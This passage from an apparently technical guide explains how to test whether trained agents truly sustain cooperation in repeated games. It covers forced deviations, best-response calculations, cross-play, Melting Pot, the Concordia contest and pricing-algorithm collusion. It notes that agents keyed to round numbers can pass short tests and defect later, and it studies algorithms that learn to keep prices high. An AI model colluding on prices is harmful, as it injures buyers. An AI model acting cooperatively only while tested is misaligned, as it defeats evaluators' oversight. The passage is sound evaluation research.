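Players who saw the state could punish for longer. After a defection, both players defected once in the poor state and once in the good state, then cooperated in the poor state before returning to normal. The defector got 2.1 over four rounds instead of 3.2. A player who remembers only one round normally can't tell the first round of mutual defection from the second, but these players could tell them apart by the state.

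Kleshnina and colleagues then changed one detail, so that the environment stayed in the poor state until at least one player cooperated. After this change, populations cooperated slightly more when they could not see the state. Ordinary win-stay lose-shift players had to cooperate once in the poor state before they could return to the good one, so a defector got 2.1 over three rounds instead of 2.4. This lower payoff was enough to deter defection without any information about the environment. When players could see the state, variants of win-stay lose-shift spread by chance and sometimes allowed defectors to invade.

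Information did more harm when recovery was slow. In a third example, any defection led to the poor state, and mutual cooperation there restored the good state with a probability of only 0.2 per round. Without information, nearly everyone used win-stay lose-shift. With information, win-stay lose-shift did worse than a rule of cooperating after mutual cooperation only if the environment was already in the good state. Once this rule was common, less cooperative strategies could invade, including permanent defection.

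Kleshnina and colleagues compared all 64 games in which the players' actions fully determined the next state. Information about the current state made no difference to cooperation in 21 games and increased it in most of the others. It substantially reduced cooperation in only two, and only for some payoffs. The study modelled evolving populations rather than reinforcement learners, but its results give designers a reason to show agents the state of the environment instead of hiding it, and then to test them in poor states.

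### Round numbers and other cues

Agents can also learn to cooperate only in certain rounds. Suppose two learners play ten-round donation games and can see the round number. They learn to defect in round ten first, then in round nine, and so on, in the order of backward induction. If training stops partway through, the agents may still cooperate in the first seven rounds. They would look reliable in a seven-round test, although more training would make them defect in earlier rounds.

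If agents' cooperation depends on the round number, changing the length of the game or showing them a false round number would reveal it. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their agents on games of random length, averaging 500 steps in the Coin Game, and tested them on games of fixed length. In the Coin Game, the network saw only the positions of the players and coins, so it had no round number from which to learn when to stop cooperating.

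Other inputs can let agents track time, such as the exploration rate and training progress that the 900 agents on a grid could see in one version of their training. These inputs no longer mean the same thing after training ends, so a developer who uses them needs to check how agents behave when the inputs change. Pricing agents can similarly come to depend on one partner, and language models on the wording of a prompt.

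## Testing a frozen pair of policies state by state

Trained agents mostly visit the few states their own policies lead to, so a tester has to place them in the others. A pair of memory-one players has only four states, so a tester can work through every step by hand.

### Freezing the policies

The tester first switches off learning and exploration. Otherwise the agents might change their rules during the test, and a return to cooperation could come from new learning instead of the rules they started with. The results apply only to the fixed agents, so if the agents will keep learning after deployment, the tester has to repeat the test on later copies.

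Some policies are random by design, and removing the randomness can turn them into different strategies. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained agents that draw each price from a bell curve, and tested them by always playing the mean. With only two actions, the similar shortcut of always taking the likelier action can mislead. It turns a generous tit-for-tat player that forgives a third of defections into an ordinary tit-for-tat player, and one that forgives two thirds into an unconditional cooperator. If an agent will act randomly in use, the tester should leave its randomness on.

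### Starting from every state

Next, the tester sets the outcome of the previous round to CC, CD, DC and DD in turn and lets the agents play on. If the rules are deterministic and the number of states is finite, play eventually returns to an earlier state and then repeats the same cycle forever. The starting states that lead to a cycle form its basin of attraction.

The table shows where play goes when both players use the same rule.

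| Rule | From CC | From CD | From DC | From DD | Long-run cooperation, average of the four starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Stays | DD | DD | Stays | 25% |
| Tit-for-tat | Stays | Alternates with DC | Alternates with CD | Stays | 50% |
| Repeat own last action | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | 50% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Stays | DD, then CC | DD, then CC | CC | 100% |
| Always cooperate | Stays | CC | CC | CC | 100% |

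All five pairs cooperate fully from CC. The other starts separate most of them, but the average can hide differences. A pair of tit-for-tat players scores 50 per cent, the same as a pair of players who repeat their own last action, although only the tit-for-tat players respond to each other. The average also gives each start the same weight, although a single mistake during cooperation can lead only to CD or DC. Reporting each start separately is therefore better.

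When the rules involve chance, the same starting state can lead to different patterns. The tester then runs each starting state many times or calculates the probability of ending in each pattern.

### Forcing deviations

To test whether an agent gains by defecting, the tester lets the pair settle (Frick allowed 50 rounds), overrides one agent's action, and then lets both agents follow their own policies again. The tester records how the partner responds, how long play takes to return to its earlier pattern, and whether the agent that deviated ends up with a higher discounted total than it would have had without deviating.

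Both players need this test. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives an example of two rules that seem to punish defection. Player 1 defects only after it has exploited its partner, and player 2 defects only after its partner has exploited it. The pair reaches CC from every starting state. If the tester forces player 1 to defect, both defect in the next round and then return to CC. With the running payoffs, player 1 gets 19.2 instead of 20, the same as if both players used win-stay lose-shift. But if the tester forces player 2 to defect, player 1 still cooperates in the next round, so player 2 could defect forever and earn 30.

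Even when both players take a turn at deviating, one round may be too short to reveal a profitable deviation. Suppose that both use player 2's rule and δ is 0.4. After one forced defection, they take turns exploiting each other. This is worth 3.10 to the player who defected first, compared with 3.33 for cooperating throughout, so the deviation appears unprofitable. But if the tester forces the same player to defect for two rounds, both players defect in the second round and then return to cooperation, and the player gets 3.53. den Boer and colleagues recommend testing permanent deviations as well as one-round ones, both towards and away from cooperation.

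In the donation game, a player can move towards cooperation only when it is defecting. If one of two grim-trigger players in DD cooperates for a round, it loses 1 and the defection continues. In games with many levels of contribution, the tester can also push an agent above its usual level while the pair is cooperating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found that pricing agents responded to an upward push in the same way as to a price cut. This suggests that the agents react to any disturbance, whether or not it harms them. The result does not rule out a working punishment because, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic collusion*, grim-trigger players also punish moves in both directions.

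### Comparing with random policies

Some pairs return to the same pattern from every state by chance. The tester can see how often this happens by comparing the trained pair with pairs of random rules.

There are 16 deterministic memory-one rules and so 256 possible pairs. Each pair maps each of the four states to a next state, and each possible map comes from exactly one pair. *A note on the Screaming Toes game* (2020) gives a formula for the probability that a random map of this kind has a single component, which here means that play ends in the same lasting pattern from every starting state. For four states the probability is 142/256, so this is true of about 55 per cent of the pairs.

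That pattern is steady cooperation in only 16 of the 256 pairs, or 6 per cent. Ending in steady cooperation is therefore much stronger evidence of learning than always ending in the same pattern.

The random rules should also cooperate about as often as the trained ones. If each entry of a random rule is C with probability p, the chance that a pair reaches CC from every state is p⁴. This is the 6 per cent above at p = 0.5, but 41 per cent at p = 0.8, so agents that have only learned to cooperate in most states will often pass the test.

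With many states, a large basin is also likely by chance. *Large Components and Trees of Random Mappings* (Mutafchiev and Finch, 2025) cites the result that the largest component of a random map contains about 76 per cent of the states on average. So a trained pair whose main basin covers three quarters of the states does no better than chance on this measure.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put 1,024 random pairs through the same forced deviations as their trained pricing agents. The trained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 99 per cent of trials and took 5 steps on average, compared with 70 per cent and 14 steps for the random pairs. Training made a difference, but a fast return does not show that deviating is unprofitable.

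### Calculating the best-response gain

Forced deviations test only the deviations that the tester thinks of. Once the partner's policy is fixed, however, the other player faces an ordinary decision problem, and dynamic programming finds the best possible play. The tester gives each state a provisional value V and then keeps replacing it with the best total available from that state:

V(s) = max [payoff now + δV(next state)],

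where the maximum is over the player's own actions. Because δ is below 1, the values settle down. The best-response gain in a state is this value minus what the player earns by following its own rule.

A win-stay lose-shift partner cooperates after CC and DD and defects after CD and DC. Let X be the value when the partner is about to cooperate and Y the value when it is about to defect. Then

X = max(2 + δX, 3 + δY) and Y = max(−1 + δY, 0 + δX).

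At δ = 0.9 the solution is X = 20 and Y = 18. The best play is to cooperate when the partner is about to cooperate and to defect when it is about to defect. Win-stay lose-shift already does this, so the gain is zero. Constant defection earns 3 every second round, for a total of 3/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8.

At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 3.33 and constant defection is worth 3/(1 − 0.16) ≈ 3.57, so a player in CC gains 0.24, or about 7 per cent, by switching to constant defection. The two players still return to CC from every state, because a frozen rule prescribes the same actions at any δ. A tester who checked only whether the players return to CC would therefore give the same verdict at both discount factors.

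The table shows the best-response gains at δ = 0.9 when both players use the same rule. The player's own last action comes first.

| Rule | From CC | From CD | From DC | From DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 8.95 | 8.05 | 17 |
| Repeat own last action | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

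A pair of policies is subgame-perfect if neither player can gain by deviating in any state. Grim trigger passes this test but fails the test of starting states, and always cooperating does the opposite.

A pair's return to cooperation is weak evidence that its players have no incentive to deviate. In 13 of the 16 pairs that reach CC from every state, at least one player can earn 30 by defecting forever. Of the 16, only the pair in which both players use win-stay lose-shift gives neither player a gain from deviating in any state.

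Deviations that use a longer memory than the partner's don't need to be tested. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* narrows the set further for partners that respond only to the other player's last n actions. If players care about long-run averages, one of the best responses to such a partner is always a deterministic rule based on the player's own last n actions. There are 16 such rules for n = 2. In the donation game, if the partner is meant to sustain full cooperation, it is enough to check the rule that always defects and the rule that defects every second round. Of these two, only the alternating rule exploits tit-for-two-tats.

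In larger games, the best deviation can differ greatly from the obvious one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved the decision problem exactly for agents with 225 states and found an average gain of 17.5 per cent, although a one-round price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs.

Percentage gains can mislead when a player earns close to nothing. A tit-for-tat player in DD earns 0 and could earn 17, so its gain can't be expressed as a percentage of what it earns. Dividing every gain by 20, the payoff from steady cooperation, avoids this problem. The gain doesn't measure harm to the partner, such as the losses of a win-stay lose-shift player who meets a permanent defector.

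### Training again with a low discount factor

Training agents at δ = 0, as suggested in the previous section, tests whether they cooperate without reciprocity. The test works at any discount factor where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, which in the running example means any δ below 1/3. A δ of 0.4 is too high because grim trigger can still sustain cooperation.

Calvano and colleagues did this with Q-learners in a pricing game. Agents that started with optimistic estimates and did not explore at random reached high prices even with δ close to zero, so punishment cannot explain those prices. Agents that started with neutral estimates and explored at random priced competitively at low δ and charged high prices only at higher δ.

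If cooperation disappears at a low δ, the result is consistent with reciprocity but does not prove it. Changing δ also changes the size of the values that agents have to learn, which can affect training in other ways.

### When the states are too many to list

An agent with a long memory or a neural network may have too many states to test them all. The tester can instead sample starting histories and measure what share lead back to cooperation. Useful samples include ordinary play with random errors added, games against varied partners, and sequences of random actions. If the agent's network keeps an internal memory, the tester needs to run it through the whole history, because setting only the last round would leave the rest of that memory unchanged. Play may also take a long time to settle, so the tester needs a time limit and should separately count the runs that exceed it.

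If the true share of states that return is S, the standard error of an estimate from N independent samples is √(S(1 − S)/N). *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) notes that this error does not depend on how many dimensions the system has. With S = 0.9, 400 samples give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, however many rounds the agent remembers.

The formula fails when every sample returns, because it then estimates the error as zero. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) handles this with the Agresti–Coull method, which in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data. If 200 out of 200 samples return, the adjusted estimate is 99 per cent, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Small basins are also easy to miss. A tester needs 299 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting a basin that contains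 1 per cent of the starting histories. These figures apply only to the kinds of histories the tester chose to sample.

**Trained exploiters.** Dynamic programming is also impractical in such games, so testers train a new agent to earn as much as possible against the frozen one. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) did this with search and reinforcement learning. In small games, its estimates of exploitability converged to the exact values. In large games, its method learned to exploit even a strong AlphaZero-style agent, which learns board games by playing against itself.

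The frozen agent is exploitable if the exploiter earns statistically significantly more than the agent's usual partner does. If the exploiter doesn't earn more, a better one still might. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) therefore treats the score of an exploiter trained against a Liar's Poker agent as a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is.

An exploiter can fail because its settings are poor, its training is too short, or it never finds the right sequence of moves. Suppose a partner reciprocates normally but cooperates unconditionally after one particular sequence of ten actions. An exploiter choosing at random would produce that sequence once in 1,024 attempts on average, and would get no reward for completing part of it.

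Testers can make a failure more informative in several ways:

- **Use different methods.** *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three exploiters from different starting points, two by reinforcement learning and one that looks a single step ahead, and keeps the best result. Scoring the winner again in new games avoids counting its luck as skill.
- **Start from a competent player.** *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) starts its exploiter as a copy of the frozen agent, so it does not have to learn this seven-player board game from nothing.
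- **Check that the exploiter works.** Against an unconditional cooperator in the running example, it should find a gain of 10. If it doesn't, its failure against another agent means little.
- **Test the agent itself.** The Diplomacy exploiter faced a network trained to imitate the main agent, because the main agent was slow to run. It scored at least 42 per cent, but the original was almost certainly harder to exploit than the imitation.

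### Training runs and pass marks

Testing from thousands of starting states can measure one pair precisely, but it gives little evidence about the method that produced the pair. To judge the method, the tester has to count how many training runs with different random seeds pass. If all ten of ten runs pass, a 95 per cent Wilson interval, as used by den Boer and colleagues, still extends down to a true pass rate of 72 per cent.

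Averages over runs can show behaviour that no single pair has. Suppose half the runs produce win-stay lose-shift and half produce grim trigger. After a forced defection, average cooperation falls to zero and then recovers to 50 per cent. Half the pairs have recovered completely and the other half never will, but the average looks like partial forgiveness. Den Boer and colleagues recommend defining punishment first and then counting how many runs fit the definition.

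The tester should fix the pass marks before seeing any results, because small choices, such as the discount factor, can change the verdict. The rules that Pal and colleagues elicited from five language models were all Nash equilibria in a game that never ended, but only two remained so when each round had a 1 per cent chance of being the last.

For the running example at δ = 0.9, a tester might require:

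- at least 95 per cent cooperation in rounds 11 to 50 from each of the four starts
- a return to CC within three rounds after either player defects once
- a best-response gain of at most 0.2 from any state, which is 1 per cent of the value of steady cooperation
- success on all three points in at least 18 of 20 training runs.

Win-stay lose-shift meets the first three requirements. Grim trigger fails the first two, tit-for-tat fails all three, and always cooperating fails only the third.

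The table matches common failures to the results that reveal them.

| Failure | Symptom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation never restarts | Full cooperation from CC, none from the other starts | Grim trigger |
| Endless retaliation | After one forced defection, players take turns defecting | Tit-for-tat |
| No response to the partner | Each player keeps its own action whatever the other does | Repeating one's last action |
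| Unconditional cooperation | Play returns from everywhere, but constant defection earns 30 | Always cooperate |
| Punishment too weak | The partner retaliates and play returns, but constant defection still pays | Win-stay lose-shift at δ = 0.4 |
| Only one player deters defection | A forced defection costs one player but benefits the other | The pair described by den Boer and colleagues |
| Punishing costs more than forgiving | No gain from CC, but a large gain from CD | Tit-for-tat |
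| Cooperation without reciprocity | New agents still learn to cooperate at δ = 0 | Q-learners that explore too little |
| Return no better than chance | Random policies with the same cooperation rate return as often | Agents that cooperate in most states regardless of the partner |
| Unreliable training | Some seeds pass every test and others fail | A mixture of win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger |

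## Testing with partners the agent has not met

The tests in the previous section pair an agent with its training partner or with an opponent built to exploit it. Neither pairing shows how the agent would do with another cooperative agent it has not met.

All-or-none players, who cooperate only after K rounds in a row in which both players chose the same action, show why agents should be tested with partners they have not met. Suppose three training runs produce pairs with K = 1 (win-stay lose-shift), K = 2 and K = 3. At δ = 0.9, each pair returns to CC from every state, and neither player can gain by deviating in any state. But each pair recovers only because both players learned to wait the same number of rounds. More tests of the same pair will not reveal that recovery fails with partners who wait a different number.

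### Cross-play matrices

The tester builds a cross-play matrix by pairing player 1 from each training run with player 2 from every run. The table shows the matrix for the three runs above. Each entry is the long-run average payoff per player per round after one mistake has interrupted cooperation.

| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run A (K = 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
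| Player 1 from run B (K = 2) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Player 1 from run C (K = 3) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 |

Training partners are on the diagonal and strangers are everywhere else. If D is the mean of the diagonal and O the mean of the other cells, the relative drop is

(D − O)/D = (2 − 0.44)/2 = 78 per cent.

The tester should record each player's payoff, because the average across the two players can hide exploitation. For example, when a player from run A meets one from run B, the player from A always tries to cooperate one round too early, so it averages −0.5 and its partner averages 1.5.

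If all nine pairings start from steady cooperation and no agent makes a mistake, every cell is 2 and the drop is zero. Cross-play therefore needs the same forced deviations and varied starts as the tests of a single pair.

The relative drop also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves the incentives unchanged but lowers the drop from 78 to 52 per cent. Measuring payoffs relative to the mutual-defection payoff, which is 0 in the running example, avoids this problem.

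A large matrix can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Eight training runs give 56 pairings of strangers but only eight independent runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe a case in which three of eight runs produced weak agents, which affected 36 of the 56 pairings. To estimate the error properly, they use each run in only one pairing of strangers. They also recommend using enough runs to capture every cluster of scores, because cross-play scores tend to fall into several distinct clusters.

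### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced the relative drop in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* and called the effect joint policy correlation. They trained pairs of independent learners in small grid worlds where each agent saw only part of the map. In one of these, laser tag, an agent scored a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light.

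On the smallest of three maps, agents that had trained together scored 30.44 points in total, while agents from separate training runs scored 20.03, a drop of 34.2 per cent. The runs differed only in their random seeds. On the two larger maps, where agents saw less of their surroundings, the drops were 62.5 and 71.7 per cent. In two other games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination, the drop was at most 2.2 per cent, presumably because the agents had little need to coordinate.

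Lanctot and colleagues then trained agents against mixtures of policies instead of a single partner. This reduced the drops in laser tag to 5.5, 8.2 and 15.0 per cent. Scores with training partners fell slightly on two of the maps and rose on the third.

### Scripted partners

Scores can drop in cross-play even when every agent follows a sound rule. The three all-or-none rules are all sound, but they fail when paired with one another because their punishments differ in length. An unsound rule can also show no drop. Agents that always cooperate earn 2 with every stranger from a similar run, but a defector could exploit any of them.

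Scripted partners help separate these cases, because the tester knows what each one does. Against a permanent defector, the all-or-none players lose 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25 per round, while an unconditional cooperator loses 1. All three therefore respond to defection, which suggests that they fail together because their conventions conflict.

A basic set has five partners. The responses below are those a designer would want from a cooperative agent in the running example.

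| Scripted partner | Response wanted | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperate, and resume cooperating after a forced defection | After one forced defection, win-stay lose-shift keeps defecting and takes 3 per round |
| Always defects | Stop cooperating within a few rounds | Always cooperating loses 1 per round |
| Forgives a third of defections | Cooperate steadily | Constant defection averages 1 instead of 2 |
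| Never forgives a defection | Never defect first, but stop cooperating if the partner has stopped for good | One trial defection leaves the agent with at most 3 instead of 20 |
| Plays tit-for-tat, but defects by mistake in one of every 20 rounds in which it should cooperate | Let isolated defections pass | Tit-for-tat ends in permanent mutual defection |

The designer chooses how the agent should respond to an unconditional cooperator. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should defect against such a partner, so a tester who wants cooperation here wants the agent to care about more than its own payoff.

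Cooperation can take much longer to recover from a mistake with a stranger than with a copy. If a win-stay lose-shift player defects by mistake against a partner who forgives a third of defections, the two need 9.5 rounds on average to return to cooperation, compared with three for a pair of the forgiving players.

A partner that makes mistakes tests whether the agent forgives enough. An agent that forgives a third of defections still cooperates with this partner in 91 per cent of rounds. Forgiveness also benefits a permanent defector, so the tester has to decide in advance how much loss to a defector is acceptable.

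Tit-for-two-tats responds suitably to all five partners, but a partner who defects every second round can still exploit it. Testing with scripted partners therefore does not replace the best-response calculation or the trained exploiters from the previous section.

### Training out arbitrary conventions

Developers can also try to prevent agents from learning arbitrary conventions. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of designing a training method whose agents work well together the first time they meet, when their developers have agreed only on the method.

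*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to show why agents that coordinate well in training can fail with new partners. Two players each pull a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Agents from separate runs usually settle on different levers, and if each of the nine is equally likely, they score only 0.11 on average when paired. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that both players can distinguish from the rest.

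Other-play leads agents to that choice by relabelling the game at random during training. In each game, each agent sees its own shuffled version of whatever is interchangeable, such as the nine equal levers. In symbols, training maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged, where J is the shared return and π₁ and π₂ are the two policies. A convention that depends on a particular label no longer works, so the agents learn one that does not.

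Hu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and exchange a limited number of hints. They shuffled the colours of the cards. The table shows average scores out of 25 for each method's 12 agents, which differed in network design and random seed.

| Training method | With training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
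| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, although ordinary self-play agents are nearly useless with strangers.

Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 with unfamiliar agents trained the same way except for the random seed. A high score with partners from the same training method is therefore weak evidence that an agent will play well with other kinds of partners.

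Wolski and colleagues tested a smaller change in partners, from different random seeds to different implementations of the same method. They trained other-play agents in 22 versions that varied in details such as network design and learning-rate schedule, then discarded the 11 versions whose agents did poorly even with their training partners. In a cooperative benchmark called Yokai, agents that had not trained together scored an average of 4.89 when they came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions. Testing with different seeds was therefore a good substitute for testing with different implementations, though the study covered only one method in one game with shared rewards.

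Other-play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. One Hanabi agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This code still works when the colours are shuffled, but a new partner has no way to know it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that other-play can have several equally good solutions that are incompatible with each other. A shared tie-breaking rule solves this, but agreeing on an arbitrary rule is what zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. Other-play also requires developers to know the game's symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) relaxes this requirement by using a wider class of relabellings, which need only preserve the expected return of policies that do best in self-play.

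In social dilemmas, other-play would not resolve the clash between the all-or-none players. Cooperating and defecting have different payoffs, so they are not interchangeable, and no relabelling turns a one-round punishment into a two-round one. Other-play also assumes that both players share every reward, and agents trained that way have no reason to punish defection. Where interests conflict, the developers may not even want the same convention, a problem Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement.

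### Melting Pot

Partners are easy to script for the donation game, but not for a world in which agents move around and harvest food. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) therefore trained the unfamiliar partners too, using special rewards to produce a desired behaviour, such as cleaning a polluted river only when others clean it.

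Melting Pot has 21 games, for two to sixteen players, and about 85 test scenarios. Agents can train in each game for as long as the developer likes, but they never meet the test partners during training. The scenarios have three forms:

- **Resident:** the agents under test are the majority, and a few strangers join them.
- **Visitor:** the agents under test are the minority and may have to follow the strangers' conventions.
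- **Universalization:** copies of one agent fill every place.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, training each on individual rewards and, except in purely competitive games, separately on rewards shared by the group. The agents trained on shared rewards did worse overall. In a stag hunt and a version of the concert game, two of the algorithms scored similarly in training with either kind of reward, but the agents trained on shared rewards scored closer to random play in the tests. These agents had only met cooperators, and defectors could exploit them.

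Shared rewards were not always worse. In Clean Up, where players must stop harvesting berries to go and clean a river, only agents with shared rewards did significantly better than random play. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfish and prosocial behaviour according to the situation.

In a game about running chemical reactions, one algorithm's agents did well in training and with unfamiliar partners, but badly when copies of a single agent filled every place. Some had specialised in one part of the work and relied on other agents to do the rest.

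The tests also recorded how the strangers fared. Agents with shared rewards usually left them better off. A tester who looks only at the agents' own scores would miss this benefit and any harm the agents do to their partners.

### The Concordia contest

A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference applied the same approach to language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest used Concordia, a text-based simulator in which a game master decides what happens after each agent describes its action.

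The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams competed only on the code around it, such as its memory and prompts. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones. The best submissions also played with each other.

The five kinds of situation were friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating a defensive alliance, and a reality show built around games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Agents appeared as both residents and visitors. Most of their partners were open to cooperation, but some scenarios included partners who were not, to test whether agents could adapt.

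The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the theoretical maximum. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that distinguished the top agents from the baseline, while the weakest agents were notably poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

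Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, so Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores may reflect overfitting to those scenarios more than the limits of language models. Current models are also far more capable than Gemma 2, but greater capability does not guarantee more cooperation, as the one-round dilemmas in *CoopEval* showed.

### Choosing a policy for unknown partners

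Melting Pot and the Concordia contest score agents that someone has already chosen to deploy. A self-interested company would make that choice with its rivals in mind, and might also let its agent keep learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) model this choice as a game. Each player picks a type of pretrained policy and a learning rate, and its payoff is what the resulting agent earns against the other player's agent. The players are two sellers in a market, so cooperation means jointly keeping prices high.

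Luo and colleagues ran 500 training games between Q-learners, which gave them 1,000 policies. They measured how well each policy did with its training partner, averaged over all starting states, and how well it did against a best response. They then selected three types:

- **Less colluding** policies earn little with their training partners but are moderately hard to exploit.
- **Colluding** policies earn a lot with their training partners but do badly against a best response.
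- **Robustly colluding** policies earn a lot in both cases.

A prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95 illustrates the measures. Steady cooperation is worth 60 in this game. Luo and colleagues calculate that tit-for-tat earns 60.2, averaged over the starting states, when its partner plays the best response to it. Win-stay lose-shift earns only 11.75 in their calculation, while its opponent earns 59.24. But the classification depends on the payoffs. In the running example at δ = 0.9, where win-stay lose-shift is a best response to itself, both players average 19 out of 20.

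When frozen policies from separate training runs were paired in the pricing game, most pairs earned less than they would have by charging the competitive price. Collusion also faded at first in earlier studies that rematched pricing agents and let them keep learning.

When agents could adapt for 10,000 rounds, about three months of price changes every 15 minutes, some collusion returned. Luo and colleagues measure collusion on a scale from 0 per cent for competitive profits to 100 per cent for monopoly profits. When the sellers had equal costs, there was one equilibrium in which both chose a colluding policy with a high learning rate, and collusion reached about 70 per cent. In another, they mixed colluding and robustly colluding policies, and collusion reached about 50 per cent. Agents that had trained together exceeded 80 per cent with little or no further learning.

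The best learning rate depended on the policy. Exploitable policies benefited from fast learning, which let them respond to a partner that took advantage of them. Robust policies generally did better with slow learning, because rapid changes damaged a rule that already worked. Adding learning after deployment can therefore make a robust agent easier to exploit.

Collusion was weaker when sellers had less time or less optimistic estimates of what they could earn. With only 3,000 rounds, the equilibrium shifted mostly to robust policies with the lowest learning rate. Unequal costs had a larger effect. The seller with lower costs chose less collusive policies because it could profit from undercutting, and collusion no longer lasted. Earlier work had found high collusion despite unequal costs, but both sellers in that work used the same algorithm with the same settings.

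Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini in a simpler version of the game with four prices and 50 rounds. They varied the record of past play that the model saw and the advice in its prompt. Without a record, it usually charged the competitive price. Versions given a record of playing against either tit-for-tat or a robustly colluding Q-learner formed equilibria with nearly full collusion. The version with the tit-for-tat record could also restore high prices after a long period of competition, but only with some partners. A tester should therefore give a language model the same kind of history that it will have in use, because a test without that history may measure a different strategy.

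## Pricing algorithms as a worked case

Two sellers in the same market face a repeated dilemma. Each would earn more today by undercutting the other, but both earn more over time if both keep their prices high. Economists call this cooperation collusion. It harms buyers, and competition authorities try to prevent it, so the case is useful for its methods, not as something to imitate. Researchers have tested pricing algorithms more fully than the agents in most other repeated dilemmas, because authorities need to know whether high prices come from a rule that punishes undercutting or only from poor learning.

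### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Much of this research uses a simulated market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and choose their prices p₁ and p₂ at the same time. Seller 1 sells to a share

q₁ = x₁/(1 + x₁ + x₂), where xᵢ = exp(8 − 4pᵢ),

of the buyers and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The remaining buyers go to seller 2 or buy nothing.

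In a single round, the equilibrium price is about 1.473, while the price that maximises joint profit is 1.925. Charging the higher price raises the sellers' profits by 51 per cent and reduces the share of customers who buy anything from 94 to 73 per cent.

If these were the only two prices, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Den Boer and colleagues calculate its payoffs as T = 0.368, R = 0.338, P = 0.223 and S = 0.118, so grim trigger would deter undercutting at any δ above 0.21. With more prices to choose from, a seller can undercut more profitably, and the threshold rises to about 0.4.

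Calvano and colleagues gave two Q-learners 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and a discount factor of 0.95. Each agent remembered both prices from the previous round, so each had 225 states and 3,375 value estimates. The agents chose prices at random at first and gradually explored less. Training typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, ending once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds.

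Across 1,000 training runs, the agents in the main experiment averaged 85 per cent on the profit scale from the previous section, where 100 per cent is the monopoly level. The figure was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to undercut its rival for a single round, at the price that maximized its profit for that round. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the original cut. Undercutting lowered the agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Calvano and colleagues interpreted the price war as punishment and the return to high prices as the reward for cooperating again.

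### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues (2023) call collusion genuine if sellers keep prices high because their rivals would retaliate against a cut, and spurious if the sellers are missing an opportunity to earn more. The distinction matters in practice because a firm would probably soon replace software that misses easy profits.

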